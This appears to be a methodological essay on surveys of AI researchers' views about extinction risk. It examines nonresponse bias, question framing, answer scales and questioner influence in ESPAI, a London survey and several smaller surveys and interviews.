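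Around 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see at most three pages before the survey requires an answer, and only the third mentions human extinction. AI Impacts calls the possible bias small, and it probably is, but under an extreme assumption it could be enough to move the median below 5%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If everyone who left would have given a lower chance, the share among everyone who opened the survey would be 0.85 × 58%, or 49.3%, and the median would fall just below 5%. That assumption is extreme because many of these people must have left because they were busy or had opened the email on a phone.

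In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 of the many thousands who declined used it. Two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, among other motives. They did not want to help advocates of slower AI progress, or disliked long-term risks drawing attention from what one called "systemic problems". AI Impacts suggests that such objections might account for roughly 10% of nonrespondents, in which case they would have little effect.

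If 10% of nonrespondents to the 2023 survey were objectors who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest were like the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would drop from 58% to about 53%, and the median would not fall below 5%. If the proportion of objectors were two in twelve, as it was among the replies, the share would drop to just under 50%. Twelve replies are too few to settle which proportion is closer to the truth. Even if they were a random sample of those who declined, which they were not, two in twelve would be compatible with a true proportion anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

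### How much bias it would take

The same calculation can cover everyone who did not reply, whatever their reason. The median for all invited researchers is at least 5% only if at least half of them would give 5% or more. Of the 15% who replied, 58% did so, which contributes 8.7 percentage points (0.15 × 58%). The other 41.3 points have to come from the 85% who did not reply. If fewer than about 48.6% of nonrespondents (41.3 / 0.85) would have given at least 5%, the median for all invited researchers is below 5%. That threshold is only about nine percentage points lower than the share among respondents.

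The 2024 median of 10% is even more sensitive to nonresponse. Only 10% of those invited replied, and about 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The median for everyone invited would fall below 10% if fewer than 49.9% of nonrespondents would have given at least 10%, a share just over one point lower than among respondents.

In the 2023 survey, 15% of people replied, and 58% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The following table shows how much more often researchers with that level of worry would have had to reply than other researchers to produce this result. Each row assumes a different true share of worried researchers and gives the response rate for each group.

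| True share giving at least 5% | Response rate among them | Response rate among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 17.4% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| 25% | 34.8% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 87% | 7% |

The true share of worried researchers could be 50% if they were only modestly more likely to respond than unworried ones, and gaps of this size do occur between other groups. In 2023, women took part at about 66% of the overall rate. If worried and unworried researchers differed that much, the median would be wrong. A true share of 10% is much less plausible, because nearly nine in ten worried researchers would have had to answer an email that didn't mention what worried them.

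The survey is therefore strong evidence that a substantial minority of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but fragile evidence that the typical researcher does. The claim about a minority is enough to test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which is one of the purposes AI Impacts gives for the survey. Even if no nonrespondent would have given 5% or more, about 1,600 respondents did.

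### Men, women and regions

AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many nonrespondents in 2023. Women were less likely to take part, and those who did generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But only about one in ten of the people invited were women, so their lower response rate can't change the overall results much. Suppose that 59% of men and 45% of women give at least a 5% chance to an extreme outcome. If women reply at 66% of the overall rate, they make up 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%, and the survey overstates the overall share giving that answer by about half a percentage point.

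People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee. They expected human-level machines sooner and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Their lower participation therefore reduces the survey's overall risk estimate, contrary to critics' suspicion that response bias inflates it.

Adjusting for such differences removes bias only if people within each group reply at the same rate whatever their opinion. If worried women from Asia are twice as likely to reply as unworried ones, giving more weight to all women from Asia still leaves the worried ones overrepresented within that group.

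### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

The organisers' best argument concerns people's prior interest in the subject. AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part. Some already know about the survey, and a handful wrote to check that interested colleagues had been invited. To see whether such people account for the result, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The choices ranged from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" (for people with a particular interest in the subject).

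Only the 10.3% who chose "a great deal" are likely to include many safety researchers. Even if all of them had given at least 5% and AI Impacts removed them from the sample, about 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%.

AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about superhuman machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn others about it. The result rules out the simplest version of the critics' case, in which campaigners produce the 5% and ordinary researchers would answer close to zero.

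But the people in this subgroup also chose to reply, and they may differ from non-respondents who had also thought "very little" about the subject. For example, one researcher who has never considered extinction might find questions about the future exciting, open the survey and write 5%. Another might regard such questions as science fiction and delete the email, although he would have written 0% if pressed. Only the first would appear in the data. The comparison also misses sceptics who have thought a great deal about the subject, concluded that the danger is imaginary and grown tired of being asked.

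The groups can also differ even if their medians are the same. Many people answer exactly 5%, so the share giving at least 5% could be several points lower among those who had thought little about the topic without changing the median. Comparing these shares, or the full distributions, would be a more sensitive test.

Unequal participation by interest would be a more serious problem if people who had thought more about the subject gave much higher estimates. In ESPAI the relationship looks weak, since respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the others. Severin Field found a clearer link in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts in which the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of his respondents had heard of instrumental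 convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown.

Learning about safety may make people worried, or worried people may read more about it, and Field's result does not show which. Either way, if familiarity and concern go together, a survey that attracts people familiar with the subject will overstate concern. Field's survey was far smaller than ESPAI and measured different things, so we can't use it to estimate how large that error would be in ESPAI.

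### Whether the organisers' names make a difference

An invitation that does not mention risk still includes the senders' names and affiliations, and the 2023 invitation linked to earlier editions of the survey. A researcher who knows AI Impacts could guess some of the questions, though the organisers think few researchers know it. In the 2024 survey, four people mentioned Katja Grace in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. The number who recognised her could be higher, since most people who recognise an organiser have no reason to mention it.

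In 2022 AI Impacts tested invitations with different logos and stated affiliations. Some showed the University of Oxford or its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk. Others showed AI Impacts itself or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation known for warning about extinction from AI, and some showed none of these names. Response rates were similar across the combinations of logos. They varied more with the stated affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. The rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with its own institute.

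AI Impacts acknowledges that Grace was trying to raise the response rate and did not design the trial as a careful experiment. She sent very small batches one after another, changed other parts of the invitation as she went, and concentrated on the versions that seemed to be working. If a batch with the Oxford logo did better, the cause could have been the logo, the new wording or the day of the week. She believes she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logos had clearly encouraged people to take part. That is reasonable for a large effect, but she could have missed a small one.

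The trial also compared response rates, not answers. Even with proper randomisation, it would have provided no evidence about whether the sponsor changes what people report, or whether a logo attracts worried researchers in place of unworried ones.

Two indirect comparisons count against a large sponsor effect. If researchers gave high figures because they recognised the organisers, groups more likely to know them should give higher estimates than other groups. AI Impacts expects recognition to be stronger among people who studied in the United States than among those who studied in Europe or Asia, and probably stronger in industry than in universities. All these groups had medians of at least 5% in 2023. The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016, when MIRI was less famous and hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts. Neither comparison is conclusive, since researchers' opinions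 could differ between regions or change over seven years for many other reasons.

AI Impacts responds to concerns about its funding by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little incentive to please funders. It also spends much of the money, around $100,000 by its account, on paying respondents, and sees no sense in paying for a less biased sample only to bias the results afterwards. This is a fair reply to an accusation of dishonesty, but it does not address the possibility that people who worry about extinction sincerely choose questions that make it prominent, regardless of funding. The better safeguard is that outsiders can inspect the work. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both the 2016 and the 2023 results, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of earlier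 years, and the code for a reanalysis is public.

AI Impacts could test the sponsor's influence at little extra cost by sending a random half of its 20,000 invitations in a university's name and the rest in its own. With about 1,400 respondents in each group, the survey would have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in the share who put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more.

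The organisers have proposed a similar test with money, in which they would pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the results change. Suppose they offered $500 to 1,000 people chosen at random, 45% replied, and the share giving a probability of at least 5% was 48% instead of 58%. Among the additional people persuaded by the larger payment, the share would then be only about 43%. If the share among all nonrespondents were that low, the overall median would fall below 5%, since this happens at any share under 48.6%. If the share in the test stayed at 58%, the argument that nonrespondents are less worried would be much weaker. However, more money would mostly bring in people who were too busy to answer for $50, and might do little to change the minds of those who, like Dietterich, had read the questions before refusing.

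## How the question and the answer scale change the reported risk

The reported risk would depend on what the questionnaire asked even if every invited researcher replied. ESPAI asks for the probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, and the median answers are 5% or 10%. When a team at University College London asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Neither result alone proves that the field is or isn't alarmed. Both can be true of the same people, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

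### Two surveys with opposite starting points

AI Impacts runs ESPAI partly to find out whether AI researchers share its concern about existential risk. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), the London team behind *What are AI researchers worried about?*, suspected that the subject already gets too much attention. They argue that the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones, and they wanted to know whether the few powerful voices in the public debate were representative of researchers.

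A research team listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open for a month in the summer of 2024 and was unpaid. It included lists of harms to tick, statements to agree or disagree with, and the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 written answers to the open question and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use ranked first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth with 3.4%.

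ESPAI also asked about concerns other than extinction. In 2023, 1,345 of its respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, ahead of the manipulation of public opinion. It had come third in London. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh in the paper's chart, which runs from most to least extreme concern. The table below compares these ratings with the closest London categories.

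| Concern | Named as the top worry (London) | Rated a "substantial" or "extreme" concern (ESPAI) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 8.8% | 86% |
| Malicious use (ESPAI: dangerous groups making powerful tools) | 10.6% | 73% |
| Inequality | 3.8% | 71% |
| Jobs (ESPAI: automation leaving most people economically powerless) | 7.1% | 47% |
| Existential risk (ESPAI: catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals) | 3.4% | over 30% |

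The comparison is rough because the categories and the two samples differ, but every concern falls to a small fraction of its ESPAI figure when respondents can name only one, and existential risk falls about as much as the others. Within the London survey, only 3.8% named inequality as their main worry, but a large majority agreed that they worried about AI harming some people more than others, so the 3.8% doesn't show that AI researchers don't care about inequality.

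Worrying about a scenario is also different from thinking it probable. Grace and colleagues note that people may call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or for both reasons. Someone may worry most about misinformation because she sees it every day, and think about extinction only when answering a questionnaire about it.

Few people in the London study mentioned human extinction first, although people who believe there is a one-in-twenty chance of it might be expected to. This suggests that many of ESPAI's 5% answers do not reflect beliefs that people think about from day to day, which fits the finding that most respondents had not thought extensively about the subject.

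### How the London team counted existential risk

The 3.4% also depends on how the coders divided answers into categories. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). ESPAI's questions about extinction include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a London answer about humans losing control of their future could fit ESPAI's outcome but not be included in the 3.4%.

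Adding all five categories gives at most 12%, which would put the combined group ahead of malicious use. The true figure is probably lower, because an answer could belong to several categories and some of these answers weren't about catastrophe. For example, one person wrote of advanced AI, "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so merging those categories would put that group back on top.

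Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges some of this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She writes that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. But her subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", is too strong, because a question about people's greatest worry cannot show that they are unconcerned about everything else.

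### Two response rates for one survey

The London survey appears in print with response rates of both 7.6% and 4%. Both are correct calculations from the same list of invitations.

| Stage | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report the first rate. AI Impacts quotes the last one, rounded down, next to its own 15% for ESPAI. The ESPAI rate includes people who stopped before the end of the survey and excludes failed addresses. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked.

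The fairest comparison is between the shares of people who finished. In ESPAI, 2,650 people finished, or 14.4% of the working addresses and 13.2% of all addresses, compared with 5.3% in London. ESPAI's completion rate was therefore between two and three times London's, a smaller difference than the figures of 15% and 4% suggest.

A low response rate is less of a problem for the London result than for ESPAI's median, because 3.4% is so far from a majority. If researchers whose main worry is existential risk were half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be 6.6%, which is still small.

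### What each team says about the other

Besides criticising the London survey's response rate, AI Impacts says that the team did not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, chose its population in a way that wasn't transparent, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts was responding to a 2025 publication, and the 2026 paper answers some of these criticisms by explaining how the team built its list and mentioning two reminders. It also says that the analysis includes only people who completed the survey and ticked "yes" on a consent form. That presumably accounts for the missing 1,058 people, although it is odd that a fifth of those who finished had not given consent. The team accepts that there is probably some self-selection, but does not compare respondents with nonrespondents as ESPAI did.

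O'Donovan and colleagues object to questions that ask for probabilities, as ESPAI's do, because they think such questions treat researchers as though they had privileged access to the future, reveal little about researchers' diversity and uncertainty, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This is a reasonable objection to the extinction question by itself. A researcher who thinks the probability of extinction is unknowable has no good way to say so in a box that accepts only a number.

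This criticism goes too far when applied to the whole survey. ESPAI let respondents add their own concerns to its list of eleven, and 115 did. Grace and colleagues emphasise how much respondents disagreed, and report that 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. They also warn against treating the answers as a reliable forecast.

The two surveys got similar answers when their questions were similar. In London, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In ESPAI, most respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

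### Asking for a year or a probability

The London and ESPAI questions are about different things. To find a framing effect, researchers need questions with the same meaning but different wording, preferably assigned at random. ESPAI has included such a test since 2016.

ESPAI asks respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks half of them how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the probability that it will happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Both versions ask about the same probability curve, so a researcher who believes there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the 50% question in the first version and "50%" to the 20-year question in the second.

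But the two halves gave very different forecasts. In 2023, the group asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, while the answers of the group asked for probabilities implied 34 years. Chance differences between the groups can't plausibly explain this, since the same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports effects of this framing on every prediction question in the 2016 survey, and in the pilot studies.

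One possible explanation is that people hesitate to give a high probability to anything only 10 or 20 years away, but will name a fairly near date when asked for the year when the chance reaches 50%. The survey doesn't test this. The organisers have no reason to prefer either version, so they average the two, which produced the published 2023 forecast of a 50% chance by 2047.

Averaging the same mixture of question versions each time makes trends easier to detect, though it doesn't reveal what researchers "really" think. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years. In 2023, even the version that produced later dates gave 34 years, so the move towards earlier dates can't be an effect of this framing.

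### Tasks and occupations

A second comparison produced a much larger gap. Some respondents forecast when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date shouldn't be later than the first, but it was more than sixty years later in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023.

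Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. If respondents understood both questions as referring to the same event, the gap is a framing effect. But only the version about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. In the version about occupations, respondents first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may well lead them to choose a later date. People may also include things in an "occupation" that they don't count as tasks, such as being responsible when something goes wrong.

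These timing forecasts could affect answers about risk, because one version of ESPAI's extinction question covers only the next 100 years. That period leaves decades in which a disaster could happen for someone who expects machines to surpass people around 2047, but almost no time for someone who expects it around 2116. Two researchers who are equally afraid of such machines could therefore give very different answers.

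### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023, the three randomly assigned versions of ESPAI's extinction question gave these results.

| Version | Respondents | Median | Share giving a high probability (about 10% or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Any AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

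A disaster caused by losing control of AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, and the same thing had happened in 2022. The medians exaggerate the difference because so many people choose exactly 5% or 10%. The shares in the last column are only four points apart, and with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Mentioning loss of control may also have a small framing effect, because a specific story can make a disaster easier to imagine.

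The 100-year version covers a shorter period, so consistent respondents would produce a lower share. The six-point difference from the general version is also harder to attribute to chance. Although the wording caused the difference, it isn't a framing effect, because the two versions are different questions.

None of the three versions of the question separates extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents assign to each. It has some evidence that extinction's share is small, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. The headlines about AI wiping out humanity, which Scientific American criticised, left out disempowerment.

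Some changes of wording have no visible effect. In 2023, ESPAI asked how much society should prioritise research on AI safety and gave four examples. Half the respondents also saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems, and the organisers found that it made no difference. Results can also differ between surveys with similar answer options. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, sampled authors from two of the same conferences. Like ESPAI, it offered outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", but the median for the worst outcome was 2%, against 5% in ESPAI.

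The organisers of the Harvard event reused ESPAI's general question, but added the word "unimpeded" and gave respondents ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in. The median answer before the event was about ten times ESPAI's 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists the wording and the answer scale as possible reasons for the gap, along with more than two years of AI progress and an audience that had chosen to attend. Without random assignment, the data can't show how much each contributed.

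### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The largest effect of this kind comes from a survey of the public, in which 912 college graduates took part. Karger and colleagues (2023) included it in their first report on a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In the tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the risks of various catastrophes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

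The graduates first gave percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median after the examples, as "1 in X" |
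|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. The ratio between them hardly changed, since AI's median was two fifths of the total before and half of it afterwards. The graduates seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how dangerous AI is compared with other threats, but not of how large any of these threats is.

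The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which mattered more. Percentages are awkward for very small risks. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that anything below 1% requires decimals. In earlier polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the most common answer among Americans for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1% (Rethink Priorities, 2024). Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million might also write 1%.

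The "1 in X" format may itself affect the reported risk. Pighin (2023) describes experiments in which people judged "1 in 20" to be more likely than "5 in 100". If small odds sound bigger in this format, people might choose a larger X to convey the same degree of doubt. But the evidence is mixed, because *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* says that frequencies with a smaller first number seem less risky. Both works are about how people react to a probability they are given, and neither suggests that the format could change an estimate by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

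The examples are a more likely cause of most of the drop. Both medians are slightly below the odds of a newborn becoming president, as we would expect if people compared extinction with the examples and judged it slightly less likely than the rarest one. Adding the missing conditions would help test this. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested giving the same rare examples as percentages, and giving "1 in X" with common examples such as the roll of a die.

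### Whether AI researchers would do the same

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents write 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers of 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them were trying to express tiny probabilities. This is a good argument against the idea that people round up, but a weaker one against the possibility that they have no number in mind and pick one that looks modest on a scale from 0 to 100, such as 5%.

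AI Impacts also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk give similar or somewhat higher estimates. They must have come across many examples of rare events, so if such examples reliably lowered people's estimates, theirs should be lower. But some of them presumably thought about AI risk because they were already worried, which could hide any downward effect of the examples.

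AI Impacts calls the experiment's result extreme and says that, to its knowledge, it has been seen only once. It adds that even if the result holds up, the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones. It is right, because the list of examples pulls answers towards the probabilities of rare events, just as a percentage scale pulls them towards numbers between 1 and 99.

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among experts, because most already had views, and among superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. The tournament's AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. If the examples lowered their estimates by four orders of magnitude instead of nearly six, that median would fall to about 1 in 330,000.

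Nobody appears to have published a replication with AI researchers, although the employee said that the institute was working on better ways to forecast small probabilities. ESPAI could run the test cheaply by giving the examples to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents. Until someone does, ESPAI's 5% is good evidence that respondents don't dismiss extinction when asked for a percentage, but much weaker evidence that they would choose one in twenty over one in a thousand.

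### Why inconsistent answers are not dishonest

The gap between 17 and 34 years is clearly a framing effect, and the sharp drop in the graduates' estimates very likely is too. The gap between tasks and occupations probably comes partly from framing and partly from respondents understanding the question differently. ESPAI's 5% and London's 3% differ because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people.

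Guarded answers can't explain the 17 and the 34 years. Both groups received the same invitation from the same organisers, with the same protection and payment, so anything that made people cautious in one group should have made them equally cautious in the other. Each respondent saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between the groups, not within any one person's answers. It suggests that many people worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever cues they found on the form.

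These results don't imply that the organisers were dishonest. Each team asked about what it considered important, published its wording, and reported results that complicate its own message. AI Impacts publicises the framing effects that make its forecasts look less reliable, and the London paper lists alignment and control beside its other categories, so readers can add that figure to the 3.4%.

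The same caution applies to laboratory staff. Suppose a company asks its engineers what worries them most and 3% mention extinction, while an outside researcher asks the same engineers for the probability of extinction and gets a median of 5%. The engineers could have answered both questions honestly, so the difference would not show that they were hiding something from their employer.

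## Small surveys and interviews in which the questioner is known

AI safety is a small field, and the people who study its members' opinions usually belong to it. Respondents often know what the questioner thinks, and may share friends or funders with them. This can make respondents franker, because the questioner already takes the subject seriously, but it can also make their answers less independent, because they know which answer the questioner would give. Two surveys published in 2021 put similar questions to overlapping groups and got averages 17 percentage points apart.

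### Two surveys of one field

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and academic groups at Oxford and Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) replied. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same loss was to result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The mean answers were about 30% and 40%, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

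Clarke, Carlier and Schuett received 75 replies to their survey of AI safety and governance researchers. They also approached MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the groups at Oxford and Berkeley, but left out OpenAI and DeepMind and added some smaller organisations. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and the median answer was about 10%. Their definition included human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if the cause was people using AI badly. The table compares this question with Bensinger's second one.

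| | Bensinger | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 | 75 |
| Cause of the loss | AI systems not doing what was intended | Any cause involving AI |
| Answer format | Blank to fill in | List of 33 percentages |
| MIRI staff among those who gave an affiliation | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
| Mean | 40% | 23% |
| Median | 30% | 10% |

The gap is especially odd because the broader risk got the lower estimate. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since two samples of this size would typically differ by only about 5 points if individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 points.

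### MIRI's share of the answers

The simplest explanation is that Bensinger heard from more people at his own institute, MIRI, which is known for its pessimism. On his second question, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean of 80%, and the 22 who named another employer gave a mean of 27.8%. If only one in 43 of these respondents had been from MIRI, as in the other survey, their overall mean would have been about 29% instead of 37%. That is only 6 points above the other survey's 23%, a difference that chance could easily produce between such small groups.

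However, this calculation leaves out the 17 respondents who didn't name an employer, whose mean was about 45%. Some of them may have worked at MIRI, since 17 MIRI staff received the survey and only five identified themselves. If the unidentified MIRI staff also averaged 80%, and the rest of this group averaged 28%, five or six of the group would have to be from MIRI to give a mean of 45%. Ten or eleven of the 17 MIRI staff would then have replied, compared with about a third of the other recipients.

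Pessimists at other organisations may instead have omitted their affiliation because they didn't want their employer's name next to a high number. If so, leaving out everyone without an affiliation removes the people who were candid only because they were harder to identify, and 27.8% is too low. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

MIRI's share of respondents also explains less of the difference between the medians. Among the 22 people who named another employer, the median was 26%, still far above the 10% in the other survey. Including OpenAI staff cannot explain the difference either, because those who replied gave a mean of about 21%, which lowered Bensinger's average.

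### The wording and the list of percentages

The two questions were meant to describe losses of similar size, but "existential catastrophe" sounds worse than a future that is "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. Clarke's team suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" despite the definition. Bensinger's question didn't define "drastically less." In the online discussion of his results, he said losing 10% of humanity's potential would qualify, while others thought the term implied losing most of it.

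Respondents' comments show how much the interpretation of a question could matter. One person who answered 50% to Bensinger's second question added that the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another answered 56% but would have answered 38% if he had taken the words literally. Their answers thus varied by 35 and 18 points depending on how they read the question, even though their views about AI stayed the same. Both differences are larger than the gap between the surveys.

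Clarke's team had tried to prevent such problems by watching about ten people complete drafts of the survey while thinking aloud. They still concluded afterwards that they had asked for precise probabilities of imprecisely defined events. When respondents interpret a question differently, the organisers may never find out, because a percentage doesn't show how the respondent understood the question.

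The answer format could also have lowered the estimates in the second survey. The list of options started at 0.0001%, had 20% in the middle, and included fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that so many low options would make respondents think low answers were normal, though he doubted that listing them first made much difference. The effect he describes resembles what happened when American graduates saw examples of rare events before estimating the risk of extinction. But people who have worked on AI risk for years should be harder to influence than graduates who may never have considered it.

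Leaving a blank for the answer can also bias responses. An adviser had recommended a list of probabilities to Clarke's team because people reason poorly about very small ones. Nobody randomly assigned the two formats, so the size of the effect is unknown. MIRI's share of the replies best explains much of the gap in the means, while the wording and the list are more likely to explain what remains of the gap in the medians.

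### Deference to a known pessimist

Respondents may also have given higher figures because they knew who was asking. Bensinger sent his survey after a public online argument in which he criticised someone for assigning low probabilities to some AI disasters. He acknowledged that the argument might have influenced people who followed it, that others might have wanted to give an answer he would approve of, and that his job at MIRI might have affected the answers.

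Bensinger also removed respondents' names before publishing the data, so he must have been able to connect at least some people with their answers. So three of Blair and colleagues' four conditions for sensitivity bias were probably met for many respondents, but the fourth, a bad consequence, is doubtful. Disagreeing with him might be slightly awkward, but disagreement about these probabilities is common in the field.

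Answers to the second question ranged from 2% to 96%, so any deference, even if strong, did not produce agreement. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a loss like the one in his first question above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did, though people who wanted to please him could easily have given higher figures.

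This evidence doesn't rule out a modest effect. Perhaps the people outside MIRI who averaged 28% would have averaged 22% if a stranger had asked. The field may be too small for a randomised experiment on the effect of the sender's name. With 22 respondents per sender and a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

### Understating the risk in public

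Before the survey, Bensinger suspected that people understate the risk in public. He thought that someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a prophet of doom. People might also fear causing a panic, encouraging countries to race each other, or having to defend an unusual view against all critics. If he was right, an anonymous survey should produce higher risk estimates than public statements.

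One commenter, who kept a database of published estimates, placed the averages from Bensinger's survey about fourth highest among roughly fifteen. This fits Bensinger's hypothesis, but the same commenter noted that three other anonymous surveys, including the 2016 ESPAI and the one by Clarke's team, had produced lower averages than Bensinger's. If anonymity were enough to bring out hidden pessimism, those surveys should have produced high averages too. The people who publish estimates may also be unusual. If the first few were optimists, other optimists may have felt more comfortable publishing theirs.

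Another commenter reported having unintentionally shaded their own estimates. In a couple of conversations with people likely to be put off by high probabilities, the commenter gave lower figures than usual for the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) within about ten years, and noticed only afterwards. The commenter added that estimates naturally vary from one occasion to the next, but that a bias is likely if they are always lower in conversations with sceptics.

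The same commenter had felt uneasy filling in another survey, expecting respected colleagues to answer 10% where the commenter was writing 65%, but gave an honest estimate anyway. These are one person's recollections, mainly about the speed of progress, but they show that people can give guarded answers without deciding to. Someone who lowers a figure when a sceptic is asking might also raise it when Bensinger is.

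### Ninety-seven interviews with researchers

Interviews give the questioner more opportunity to influence answers, because respondents can see and hear the questioner's reaction to each one. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the website that presents the results, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences in 2021. Gates found the other five through recommendations.

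Gates's email invitation offered money for a conversation about how researchers see AI and its future, and did not mention AI safety. In *Re: “Targeted Outreach to Experienced Researchers”*, Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and thought this had favoured friendly, sociable people with time to spare. At that rate, Gates would have needed more than 1,800 invitations to find 92 interviewees. As with ESPAI, the vague invitation should have limited how much researchers' opinions affected who took part, but friendly people may also be more inclined to agree with an interviewer.

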